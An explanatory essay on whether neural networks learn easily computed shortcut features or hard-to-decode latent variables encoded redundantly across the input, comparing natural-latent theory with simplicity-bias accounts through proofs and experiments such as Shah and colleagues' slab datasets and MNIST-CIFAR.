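# Simple shortcuts against redundantly encoded latents: how to test what a neural network learns

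## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function's outputs match the correct answers in a set of examples. Usually many functions would match those answers equally well, but they can disagree on new inputs, so it matters which one training produces. In one version of this problem, a network could learn either a variable that is easy to compute but appears in only one place in the input, or a variable that is hard to compute but is encoded in many parts of the input. Two lines of theory make opposite predictions about which one the network will learn.

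Suppose a network has to label strings of zeros and ones. Each string is a marker bit followed by eight passages of twenty bits. In every training example the marker equals the label, so the network can get the answer by copying that bit. Each passage also encodes the label. A fixed set of five positions, different for each passage, contains an odd number of ones when the label is 1 and an even number when it is 0, and the remaining positions are random. Any one passage is therefore enough to work out the label. But four or fewer bits of a passage give no information about the label, so a network that uses the passage has to find the right five positions and combine them all.

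A network that copies the marker and a network that decodes the passages make the same predictions on the training data. Their predictions differ on conflict examples, such as a string whose marker is 1 but whose passages encode 0.

### Terms

The target (Y) is the quantity the network learns to predict, which here is the label. The data-generating process is the procedure that produces the examples, including any random steps. In this example, a coin flip sets a hidden bit, and fixed rules write that bit into the label, the marker and the passages. A latent variable is a quantity in that process that the input does not show directly, such as the unknown bias of a die when the input is a list of its rolls. The latent (Λ) in the example is the hidden bit as the eight passages encode it, and each passage is called a chunk. A feature is anything one can compute from the input, such as the number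 of white pixels in a picture.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" to mean a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated shape. Their definition depends on an intended solution (here, shape), and they concede that what counts as intended depends on the observer. For the contest between marker and passages, a narrower definition is enough. The shortcut (S) is the easily computed variable that appears in one place in the input and is at least as accurate as the latent during training.

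Two quantities from information theory describe how much one variable reveals about another. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

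I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

If labels 0 and 1 are equally common, a marker that always matches the label has 1 bit of mutual information with it. A marker that matches nine times in ten has about 0.53 bits, and one that matches half the time has none.

By these definitions, the marker in the example has 1 bit of information about the label. Each whole passage also has 1 bit, and each single position inside a passage has zero. Mutual information does not measure the difficulty of decoding, so a passage that takes a long search to unscramble has the same value as a marker that can be read directly. It also cannot distinguish the shortcut from the latent in the training data, where the two are equal on every input. They differ in where they appear in the input and in how much computation it takes to extract them, so comparing them requires a measure of complexity as well as one of information.

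### The two accounts

According to simplicity-bias accounts, training favours simple functions of the input over more complex ones that predict equally well. Experimenters have observed this tendency in many kinds of network. If these accounts are right, the network will copy the marker and make little use of the passages.

According to natural-latent accounts, many kinds of learning systems tend to represent a variable that meets two conditions. Each chunk alone determines the variable (the redundancy condition), and the chunks are statistically independent once the variable is known (the mediation condition). The hidden bit meets both conditions across the eight passages, so these accounts predict that the network will represent it.

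The emphasis on redundancy comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. His essay *Abstractions as Redundant Information* begins by asking what makes "pencil" a useful concept. Someone who does not know that pencils have graphite cores could learn it from nearly any of the world's many pencils, then predict what is inside the others. The same redundancy exists within a single spinning gear, where any small patch of metal is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear turns.

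Wentworth made the idea precise with a procedure called resampling. It discards the value of one variable in a set and draws a new value from that variable's distribution given all the others. After many repetitions with different variables, whatever information survives is redundant. A coin flip and an accurate written record of it survive indefinitely, because each can be restored from the other. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each round has a roughly 20% chance of losing the original value, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about it is left. Wentworth reports starting from an earlier result, the Telephone Theorem, which concerns the information that persists across many layers of a system, then reaching this definition, and arriving at the pencil intuition last.

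This definition can count trivial information as redundant. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to a longer critique of Wentworth's programme, describes a system in which every variable appears exactly twice. All the information in that system survives when one variable at a time is resampled, so all of it counts as redundant, however trivial it is. The appendix recommends studying information that survives when several variables are resampled at once. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later adopted a redundancy condition that is also stricter than the resampling test, since each chunk has to determine the latent without help from the rest. That condition can still be met with only two chunks, which is a reason to vary the number of chunks that encode the latent, the copy number (n), in experiments. In the example, n is eight.

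### Four combinations

Simplicity and redundancy are separate properties, so a variable can have either, both or neither.

| Type of variable | Version in the example | Simplicity-bias accounts | Natural-latent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and redundant | A plain marker bit in every passage | Favoured | Favoured |
| Simple and non-redundant | One marker bit at the front | Favoured | Not favoured |
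| Complex and redundant | A hidden bit scrambled into eight passages | Not favoured | Favoured |
| Complex and non-redundant | A hidden bit scrambled into one passage | Not favoured | Not favoured |

An experiment can pair two of these types in six ways. If the two variables are equally simple, only the natural-latent account predicts which one the network will prefer. If they are equally redundant, only simplicity bias does. Both accounts predict that the network will prefer a simple, redundant variable to a complex, non-redundant one. Their predictions conflict only when a simple, non-redundant variable is paired with a complex, redundant one, as the marker is with the eight passages.

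Natural data seldom contain this pairing. Geirhos and colleagues discuss image classifiers that recognise cows on pasture but miss them on a beach, which suggests that the networks rely on grass. Grass is easy to detect and fills much of the picture, so either its simplicity or its redundancy could explain the result. Standard examples of natural latents have the same problem. One can read the colour of a bicycle off any small patch of its frame, or estimate the speed of a gear by averaging the motion of the atoms in one patch. Both variables are redundant, but they are also trivial to compute. A better candidate for a pure shortcut is the metal token in one hospital's X-ray scans, which a pneumonia classifier used to identify the hospital. But the competing signs of disease may not have been spread redundantly over the scan.

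A deeper reason for the overlap is that repetition itself can make a variable easier to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the target in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Replicating a feature or increasing its range of values can raise its availability. In one experiment they drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class, and varied their sizes. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the larger object, and when the difference in size was great enough, it did so even if the larger object's colour was less predictive. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) similarly reports that preference for a feature rose with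 the number of pixels that displayed it. When signal strength was equal, the networks showed no preference among colour, shape and texture.

If a network picks the variable that recurs throughout an image, that is weak evidence for the natural-latent account. Recurrence may have helped only by making the variable easier to extract, and simplicity bias already predicts something close to a preference for easily extracted variables. Scrambling is meant to break the link between recurrence and ease of extraction, since a variable that is hard to extract from one scrambled copy may still be hard to extract from eight. An experimenter has to measure whether the extra copies make it easy.

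The literature also uses "redundant" in another sense. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), two features "redundantly" predict a label when either would suffice, as when all objects of a given shape have the same colour. The marker and the hidden bit are redundant in that sense, but the redundancy condition is about encoding one variable in many chunks.

### Why agreement between models does not settle it

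A large body of work finds that separately trained networks come to represent data in similar ways, which may seem to support natural latents. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network assigns to an input. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model Wikipedia images and the language model the captions, then measured how much each item's nearest neighbours among one model's vectors overlapped with its nearest neighbours among the other's. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models. It reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

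The finding is ambiguous because it could have any of the three causes they list. Networks might converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, or because larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. The third possible cause is simplicity bias: if all networks favour the simplest fit, and larger ones favour it more strongly, they will arrive at the same representation. Wentworth and Lorell cite the same paper as evidence that different systems arrive at common concepts. Both accounts therefore predict some convergence.

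The size of the effect is also in dispute. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways in which larger models can look more alike without being so. They started by asking why two random networks that have never seen any data should have a similarity score above zero, as Brbić explains in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026). Wider models can score higher because, for measures that compare all the pairwise similarities in two models at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), the expected score of unrelated representations grows with the ratio of vector length to sample size. Deeper models can score higher because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, and more layers mean more chances of a high score by chance.

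The remedy was to shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times, repeat the search for the best layers and recompute the score each time, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling produces. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but that there is little evidence they agree on the overall geometry. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

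Later work has questioned both halves of that conclusion. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap among the ten nearest fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They infer that image and text models share broad categories but little fine detail. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the ten nearest items in a larger pool lie closer together, which makes the test finer and explains at least part of the fall. They also found that the shuffling correction can distort a trend when applied to the best match over layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, it turned a size trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, but the corrected trend kept its direction in comparisons at a fixed middle or last layer. Convergence in overall geometry is therefore still an open question.

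Even an undisputed measurement of convergence would not decide between the accounts, because two networks that both copy the marker bit would represent the strings alike, and so would two that both decode the passages. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what representations converge towards, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a criterion for what a representation is about, a spurious correlation can pass for a genuine one. In *Natural Abstractions*, their critique of Wentworth's programme, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan separate the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. Evidence of convergence bears on the first hypothesis, whereas testing whether a network learns the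 marker or the passages bears on the second.

Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. A network that learns a single label from marked strings is an extreme case of a special-purpose system, so someone who firmly believes in convergence could still expect the network to copy the marker.

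## What the natural-latent account predicts

The natural-latent account combines a theorem about probability distributions with a less formal argument that trained systems should behave in line with it. The theorem applies exactly to the strings with a marker and eight passages, but it gives no reason to expect a network to decode the passages rather than use the marker. That prediction depends on the less formal argument, which is much weaker.

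### The two conditions with their errors

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the chunks. A mediator is a variable M that makes the chunks independent, so that someone who knows M learns nothing about one chunk from the others. Rolls of a die of unknown bias are related, because a run of sixes makes another six more likely. For someone who already knows the bias, they are independent. Real data rarely meet this condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error of ε_med bits:

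D_KL(P[M, X₁, …, Xₙ] ‖ P[M] P[X₁|M] ⋯ P[Xₙ|M]) ≤ ε_med.

The left side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the true distribution is from one in which M accounts for every relation between the chunks. With two chunks, it equals I(X₁;X₂|M), the information that one chunk still gives about the other once we know M.

A redundant variable R is one that each chunk determines on its own, to within ε_red bits:

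H(R|Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every i.

A natural latent meets both conditions, as the hidden bit does across the eight passages, with both errors at zero.

Many distributions have no natural latent. Two chunks have an exact one only if some fixed constraint links them and they are otherwise independent. For two passages, the constraint is that both encode the same bit. Two regions of a gas at equilibrium must both give nearly the same estimate of temperature, but the chaotic motion of the molecules leaves the regions almost independent otherwise.

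### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is redundant over the same chunks, then M determines R. Two chunks are enough to prove it.

In the exact case, either chunk is enough to compute R, as f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂). The two chunks are independent when M is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. They are also always equal, since both equal R. If R takes the value r with probability p for that fixed M, the probability that both functions give r is p × p because they are independent, but it is also p because they are equal. So p² = p, and p must be 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of M.

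The version with errors takes four steps.

1. The uncertainty about R given M has two parts, one that X₁ would remove and one that it would leave: H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|M,X₁).
2. The part that X₁ leaves is at most H(R|X₁), because knowing M as well cannot increase the average uncertainty.
3. X₁ gives no more information about R than it gives about R and X₂ together, so I(R;X₁|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(R;X₁|M,X₂).
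4. The first of those terms is at most ε_med. The other is at most H(R|X₂), because X₁ cannot remove more uncertainty about R than X₂ leaves.

Adding these up gives

H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Because a natural latent Λ is redundant, every mediator determines it, so no mediator can contain less information than Λ (minimality). Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every redundant variable, so no redundant variable can contain more information than Λ (maximality). Any two natural latents over the same chunks therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label the same information (uniqueness). If the mediation and redundancy conditions hold only approximately, so do these results, to within the bound above.

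The first passage of a string illustrates minimality. Its twenty bits determine the hidden bit, so someone who knows them can learn nothing more about one remaining passage from another. The whole passage is therefore a mediator, but not a minimal one, because it contains nineteen bits of information that no other passage shares and that mediation does not need. Removing that information leaves only the hidden bit.

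Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are the chunks, the bias is the mediator, and the median of the first batch is the redundant variable. Given the bias, the batches are exactly independent, so ε_med is 0. The first batch determines its own median, but given only the second batch, the uncertainty about that median averages 0.058 bits.

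A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction. The median is significantly uncertain only when the bias is that close to one half, which happens about 6% of the time. In those cases the uncertainty is roughly one bit, so the average over all cases is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, at 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound uses the larger redundancy error for both batches. Wentworth and Lorell leave a tighter bound as an exercise. It follows from the four steps above, where H(R|X₁) = 0 and H(R|X₂) = 0.058 give a total of 0.058 bits. The example also shows that the theorem works in only one direction. The bias nearly determines the median, but the reverse does not hold, because the median is redundant but not a mediator.

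*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" as having a small conditional entropy, and leaves open whether this implies other senses of the phrase. For a variable with two values, if 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time. But a small conditional entropy doesn't limit how long it takes to work out that guess.

### Strong and weak redundancy

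The condition used so far is strong redundancy, which requires that each chunk alone be enough to estimate the latent. For example, a thermometer in any part of a bucket of water at equilibrium gives the temperature of the whole bucket. Earlier work on natural latents used weak redundancy, which requires only that the latent can still be estimated when any one chunk is left out. For example, a single roll of a die gives little idea of its bias, but 999 rolls give almost the same estimate as 1,000.

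*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a test with 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity. Any 23 of the measurements gave only 0.030 bits less information about the quantity than all 24 did, but a single measurement gave 2.139 bits less. So the quantity is a good natural latent on the weak definition and a poor one on the strong definition.

The results use different definitions of redundancy. The bound of ε_med + 2ε_red needs strong redundancy over at least two chunks. With many chunks, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* derives only weak redundancy as a requirement for guaranteed translation between agents. Any set containing all the chunks but one is a mediator, so a variable that every mediator determines must be a function of each such set. With exactly two chunks, "all but one" means one, and the definitions coincide. *Calculating Natural Latents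 via Resampling* also gives a way to construct a latent without knowing it in advance, by redrawing every chunk at once from its distribution given the others. If a good natural latent exists, the constructed one is worse by at most a bounded amount, but the proof needs strong redundancy over at least three chunks.

Grouping variables into larger chunks often turns weak redundancy into strong redundancy. For example, if we split a thousand rolls of a die into two chunks of 500, each chunk gives a good estimate of the die's bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping because their error bound for the weakly redundant version grows with the number of chunks.

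Natural latents also differ in whether the chunks have to reveal the latent's exact value. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs and a person gets goose pimples when the temperature is below about the same threshold. Each sign gives nearly all the information about temperature that both give together, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about one sign from the other. But neither sign reveals the exact temperature, so temperature is a stochastic natural latent, while "above or below the threshold" is a deterministic one. In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that an approximate stochastic natural latent always comes with a deterministic one of comparable quality, but one step was invalid.

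A computer-checked proof for two chunks followed in August 2026. It bounds the deterministic latent's total error at 1,771 times the stochastic latent's, and later versions reduced the factor to 96. With a factor of 96, a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits gives a bound of 0.96 bits, which is nearly useless for a one-bit variable. Numerical searches suggest that the true factor is close to 2. The size of the factor matters for natural data, where latents are usually noisy, but not for the string example, where every passage reveals the hidden bit exactly.

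### What the theorem leaves out

Wentworth and Lorell developed the theorem to study translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe but may explain those observations with different latent variables. If both latents are mediators between two chunks, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. This condition is sufficient by minimality. It is also necessary because Bob could use either chunk as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each.

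The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob are ideal Bayesian reasoners who already make the same predictions. It doesn't account for the training process that led to those predictions, how much computation a latent takes, or a label that a system has to output. A network trained to label strings doesn't have to model the passages at all, so its internal variables may not mediate between them, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

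The marker creates a more serious difficulty. In training, the marker and the hidden bit have the same value in every string, so the passages are independent given the marker, and each passage determines it. The marker therefore meets both conditions over the passages, and by uniqueness it carries the same information as the hidden bit. A network that copies the marker already represents the natural latent of the training data, in the only sense that the theorem defines.

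An experiment can distinguish the two variables only if they sometimes disagree. If the marker is wrong in one string out of ten, each passage leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, and the marker is no longer a natural latent. But the passages then predict the label better than the marker does, so a network might learn to use them for that reason alone. A defender of the natural-latent account could answer that real learners train on many kinds of data, and that a marker that is reliable in one kind will fail in others. That may be true, but the prediction is then about broadly trained systems, and training a network only on perfectly marked strings does not test it.

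Theorems about training look quite different. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof about deep linear networks, which have many layers but can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. When stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, trains two such networks of different sizes on different data, every pair of layers ends up with the same representation up to a rotation. Most solutions that fit the data equally well lack this property, so the training method must select for it. The proof also suggests at least six ways the convergence can fail. The proof does not carry over directly to the strings, because no weighted sum of random bits correlates with whether the number of ones in five chosen positions is odd or even. A network that outputs only weighted sums therefore cannot even approximate the answer from a passage.

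### The informal argument and how far it reaches

Wentworth and Lorell's case for trained systems is brief, and they describe it as intuition. It has two parts, one based on minimality and the other on maximality.

The argument from minimality applies to systems that predict some observations from others and must pass the information they use through a narrow channel. The channel has no room for irrelevant detail, and a natural latent is the smallest variable that keeps everything the chunks share. One would therefore expect such systems to represent natural latents at their bottlenecks.

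The natural-latent account is convincing for a network that reads seven passages and has to predict the eighth. The hidden bit is all that the seven passages reveal about the eighth, so a one-bit channel should carry that bit. But a marker added to the input supplies the same bit, takes up the same room in the channel, and is far easier to obtain. Bandwidth limits how much information a network can carry, regardless of how hard that information is to extract. A network trained only on the label has even less use for the passages, because it never has to predict one part of the input from another. A network without a narrow channel can carry whole passages forward without decoding them.

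The argument from maximality is that a system that must keep working when individual inputs are missing or wrong should tend to track a natural latent. Such a system should rely on information it can recover from other inputs, and a natural latent contains all the information that every chunk shares.

This part of the argument at least distinguishes the candidates. A network that copies the marker fails if someone changes one bit, whereas a network that decodes all eight passages and takes a majority vote can tolerate three wrong passages. A network that decodes a single passage is hardly more robust than one that copies the marker, since changing any one of five bits reverses its answer. To gain the protection the argument describes, a network has to learn several decoders, each for a different set of positions. But ordinary training rewards robustness only if some training inputs contain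 errors. When the marker is right in every training example, copying it gives a perfect score, and learning the decoders as well cannot improve on that.

An experimenter could create the missing pressure by deleting the marker from some training strings. But the latent would then be available more often than the shortcut, and the network might rely on the passages because they were more useful in training. The informal argument is therefore strongest when the passages already have some other advantage.

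### The prediction and the role of copy number

Advocates of natural latents usually also think that learning systems tend to compute these variables from the chunks that encode them, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. We can test this claim on the strings. If a network has learned the latent from the passages, it should represent the bit they encode even on a conflict example, where the marker has the opposite value. If the network also uses that representation to answer, its output should agree with the passages.

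If networks prefer the latent because it is redundant in the theorem's sense, that preference should jump when the number of passages n goes from 1 to 2, then stay level. With one passage there is no redundancy, so the theorem does not apply. With two exact copies both errors are zero, so the bound is zero and more copies cannot reduce it. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* argues more generally that, under strong redundancy, only two or three variables are needed to establish that two agents' latents match.

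This holds only if the list of chunks excludes the marker. The marker and a single passage together satisfy both conditions, since each reveals the hidden bit and they are otherwise unrelated. If the marker counts as a chunk, the threshold is met at n = 1, and even the jump disappears.

When copies are noisy rather than exact, the theory supports a gradual effect of copy number, because extra copies correct one another's errors. Suppose each passage encodes the wrong bit one time in ten, independently of the others. One passage then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent, and the bound for a pair of passages is 0.94 bits, which is close to useless. With eight passages in two groups of four, each group leaves about 0.08 bits, and the bound falls to about 0.16 bits.

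Many people would still expect a gradual effect, because a variable with fifty copies is more redundant than one with two. The robustness argument could allow for this, since more copies let a system survive the loss of more inputs, but it implies no particular rate at which the preference should grow. A steady rise in reliance on the latent as copies are added would therefore need a separate explanation. An obvious one is that extra copies make the latent easier to learn.

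### Objections

The most detailed criticism is the 2023 critique by Jenner, Lang and Chan, which predates the theorem in its present form. One of their objections, that information theory ignores how a variable is encoded, applies directly to scrambled passages. Their example is a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but not feasible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input but gives no practical help in recovering it. Two systems could therefore hold the same latent in the theorem's sense and be unable to translate between their versions. Wentworth agreed entirely, and said that encoding had become the main subject of his work. The objection still applies when an easy variable competes with a hard one, because the 2025 theorem has no measure of how much computation a variable takes.

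They also objected that redundancy depends on how one divides up the world. If two particles' positions are either both positive or both negative, each position reveals the shared sign. But physicists can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and that description contains no redundancy. Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours some divisions over others, since no creature's senses mix the states of five distant places. Jenner was not persuaded, because the centre of mass is a reasonable thing to describe.

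The strings have the same weakness. An experimenter could divide the 160 bits of the eight passages into twenty columns, with the first bit of every passage in the first column, the second bits in the second, and so on. Each column would hold at most one relevant bit from any passage and give no information about the label. The latent would go from fully redundant to not redundant at all, although the strings are the same. The experimenter can define the passages as the chunks, but nothing leads a network that receives 161 bits in a row to divide them that way unless its architecture or the data encourage it. A related problem arises with everyday concepts that show up only when many parts are read together, such as a dog described atom by atom.

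Jenner, Lang and Chan also noted that the theorems of the time described infinite limits, while useful abstractions hold over limited distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this, and the 2025 theorem addresses much of this objection by giving explicit errors for finite sets of chunks. They were also worried that no major test had appeared almost two years after Wentworth announced a plan to test the ideas empirically. Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on small networks trained to read handwritten digits, and that he was more concerned with reaching the right theory quickly than with producing evidence that would convince outsiders. That is a defensible way to do research, but it leaves others with little evidence that trained networks prefer redundant variables.

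Another difficulty is that natural data may contain far too many natural latents for any system to learn. A collection of dogs has a latent for what all dogs share. The three-legged grey dogs among them have another that also includes information about legs and fur, and every other subset has its own. Uniqueness does not narrow the choice, because it applies only after someone has chosen the chunks. Some further principle, perhaps usefulness, frequency or simplicity, must determine which latents are worth learning. If it is simplicity, the natural-latent account is incomplete without simplicity bias. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* describes a related theory, condensation, which offers measures for choosing among latent-variable models and identifies when two agents will use the same latent variables. Its assumptions, like the theorem's, are about the agents'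 models. The strings avoid the difficulty because every subset of passages shares the same single bit, so they cannot show how a system would choose among many latents.

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, proposed in 2026, offers a different explanation for why learning systems often arrive at similar concepts. On this view, they do so when they face similar data and pressures, and a change in architecture or training can break the similarity. Evolution provides an analogy. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved similar bodies because they all had to swim fast, but that shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look very different. Natural latents are one source of convergence among several, and their existence does not determine which concepts a particular learner will use.

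Supporters of the hypothesis point to image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers label most photographs as people would, but a change that people barely notice can make one classify an apple as a toaster. Classifiers that process each image at several resolutions are much harder to fool, and the changes that still fool them tend to make sense to people. For example, an attack that makes one classify a cloud as a mountain adds a dark outline and leaves the white areas to look like snow. Both kinds of classifier learn from ordinary photographs, so the photographs alone cannot explain why only one kind resembles human vision so closely.

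This hypothesis fits well with what the theorem leaves open, but either outcome of a single experiment would be consistent with it, since a network might copy the marker under some pressures and decode the passages under others. Its distinctive prediction is that networks with different architectures or training methods should differ in how much they rely on the latent, even when they learn from identical strings. If they do, the redundancy of the strings cannot fully explain what any one of them learned.

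## What simplicity-bias accounts predict

By 2020, several researchers had proposed that neural networks do well on new data because training favours simple functions, but they usually left "simple" vague. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined it precisely and built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones all predicted the same label. Their experiment is the closest one to the contest between the marker and the passages, and it predates the present form of the natural-latent theorem by five years.

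### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Each feature in Shah and colleagues' synthetic data is a single number. A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. A slab feature covers a similar range, but the two classes alternate in bands along it. With five bands a classifier needs four thresholds, and with seven it needs six. They used this count as their measure of complexity, defined as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from the feature.

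In their main dataset, each example has one linear feature and 49 five-band slabs, and any one of the 50 determines the label. They then rotated the data at random, so that every number the network received was a mixture of all 50 features.

In the paper's data, each slab determines the label, and the slabs are independent given the label. The label therefore meets both conditions for an exact natural latent over the slabs, with a copy number of 49, and the linear feature acts as the shortcut. The data don't match the strings exactly, because a slab is much easier to decode than the parity of five bits and, after the rotation, the slabs are no longer separate parts of the input.

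To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with one drawn at random from the whole dataset. The feature then keeps its usual range of values but no longer indicates the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network relied on that feature alone, and if accuracy does not change, the network did not use it.

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all did no better than chance when the linear feature was randomised. Randomising every slab at once changed neither their answers nor the numerical scores behind those answers. A network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the linear feature when the data contained 249 slabs. Yet when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

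If redundancy in the theorem's sense made networks favour a latent, their reliance on the slabs should have risen sharply as soon as there were two. Some smaller datasets had one, three or six seven-band slabs, and randomising the slabs made no difference in any of them.

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with pictures. Each picture in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. A zero always appears with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit and were unaffected when the photographs were randomised.

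Every feature in these synthetic datasets predicted the label perfectly, and the photographs nearly did, since one classifier trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy. A network that had learned the simple feature had little or nothing to gain from the complex ones. The experiments therefore show which features training favors when several predict the label about equally well.

Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the amount of regularisation did not alter the outcome. Shah and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attacker has shifted slightly in the most damaging direction. This matters for the argument that a system under pressure to be robust will draw on redundant information. They used ten five-band slabs and ten seven-band slabs. A classifier that used only the simpler five-band slabs could withstand shifts of up to 0.30,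 while one that used all twenty could withstand shifts of up to about 0.62.

Against attacks of up to 0.25, networks with 1,000 hidden units per layer became fully robust by using the simpler slabs alone. Against attacks of 0.30 or more, robustness required the complex slabs too, but training collapsed and accuracy stayed at 50%. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to optimisation problems. Pressure for robustness was not enough to make these networks use redundant features, but it may still favour such features under a better training method.

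They also proved that the bias occurs in a network with one hidden layer when the input has one linear feature, one three-band slab and many coordinates of pure noise. After a fixed number of gradient descent steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab, where d is the number of coordinates. The weights on the slab have barely moved from their random starting values. The proof covers only one slab, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for a latent with many copies.

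In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a four-layer fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR. After ordinary training, replacing the digit in each test image with one from the wrong class reversed nearly every answer, while swapping the photographs changed almost nothing. Training with Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker directions in the weights a larger share of each update, did not make the network use the photographs either.

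Yunis then trained networks in successive rounds, each time finding the three input directions to which each layer's weights responded most strongly and preventing later networks from using them. In the first round, the strongest directions in the first layer looked like a zero and a one. Later networks used finer and finer details of the digits. Once most of these were blocked, the networks began to use the photographs, and swapping the photographs produced error rates of 60% or more. The networks could therefore learn the photographs, but did so only when they had no easier way to reduce their errors.

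These tests measure only a network's answers, and a network might represent the vehicle without using it. Yunis therefore trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to tell cars from trucks. The probe reached 65% accuracy on networks from early rounds and 69% on networks from late rounds, compared with 50% for chance. Networks whose answers hardly depended on the photographs evidently still contained some information about them. But Yunis warns that the probe was nearly as large as the original network, which probably inflated both figures. Each picture also contains only one photograph, so MNIST-CIFAR cannot show whether redundancy would have made the representation stronger.

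### Simple functions fill more of parameter space

One explanation for these results starts from untrained networks. Many different settings of a network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) compute the same function. If far more settings compute simple functions than complex ones, a search through the settings is more likely to end at a simple function.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this idea on a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They set the parameters at random up to ten billion times, without training, and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, though even one repeat would be very unlikely if every function were equally likely. All the frequent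 functions were simple. A curve that fitted the counts well implied that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

They explain the pattern with an upper bound on the probability P(f) that random parameters compute the function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length of the shortest program that produces its table of outputs. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The theory behind the bound shows that any bias must stay within this limit, but it does not prove that a network has a bias. The evidence for that comes from the sampling.

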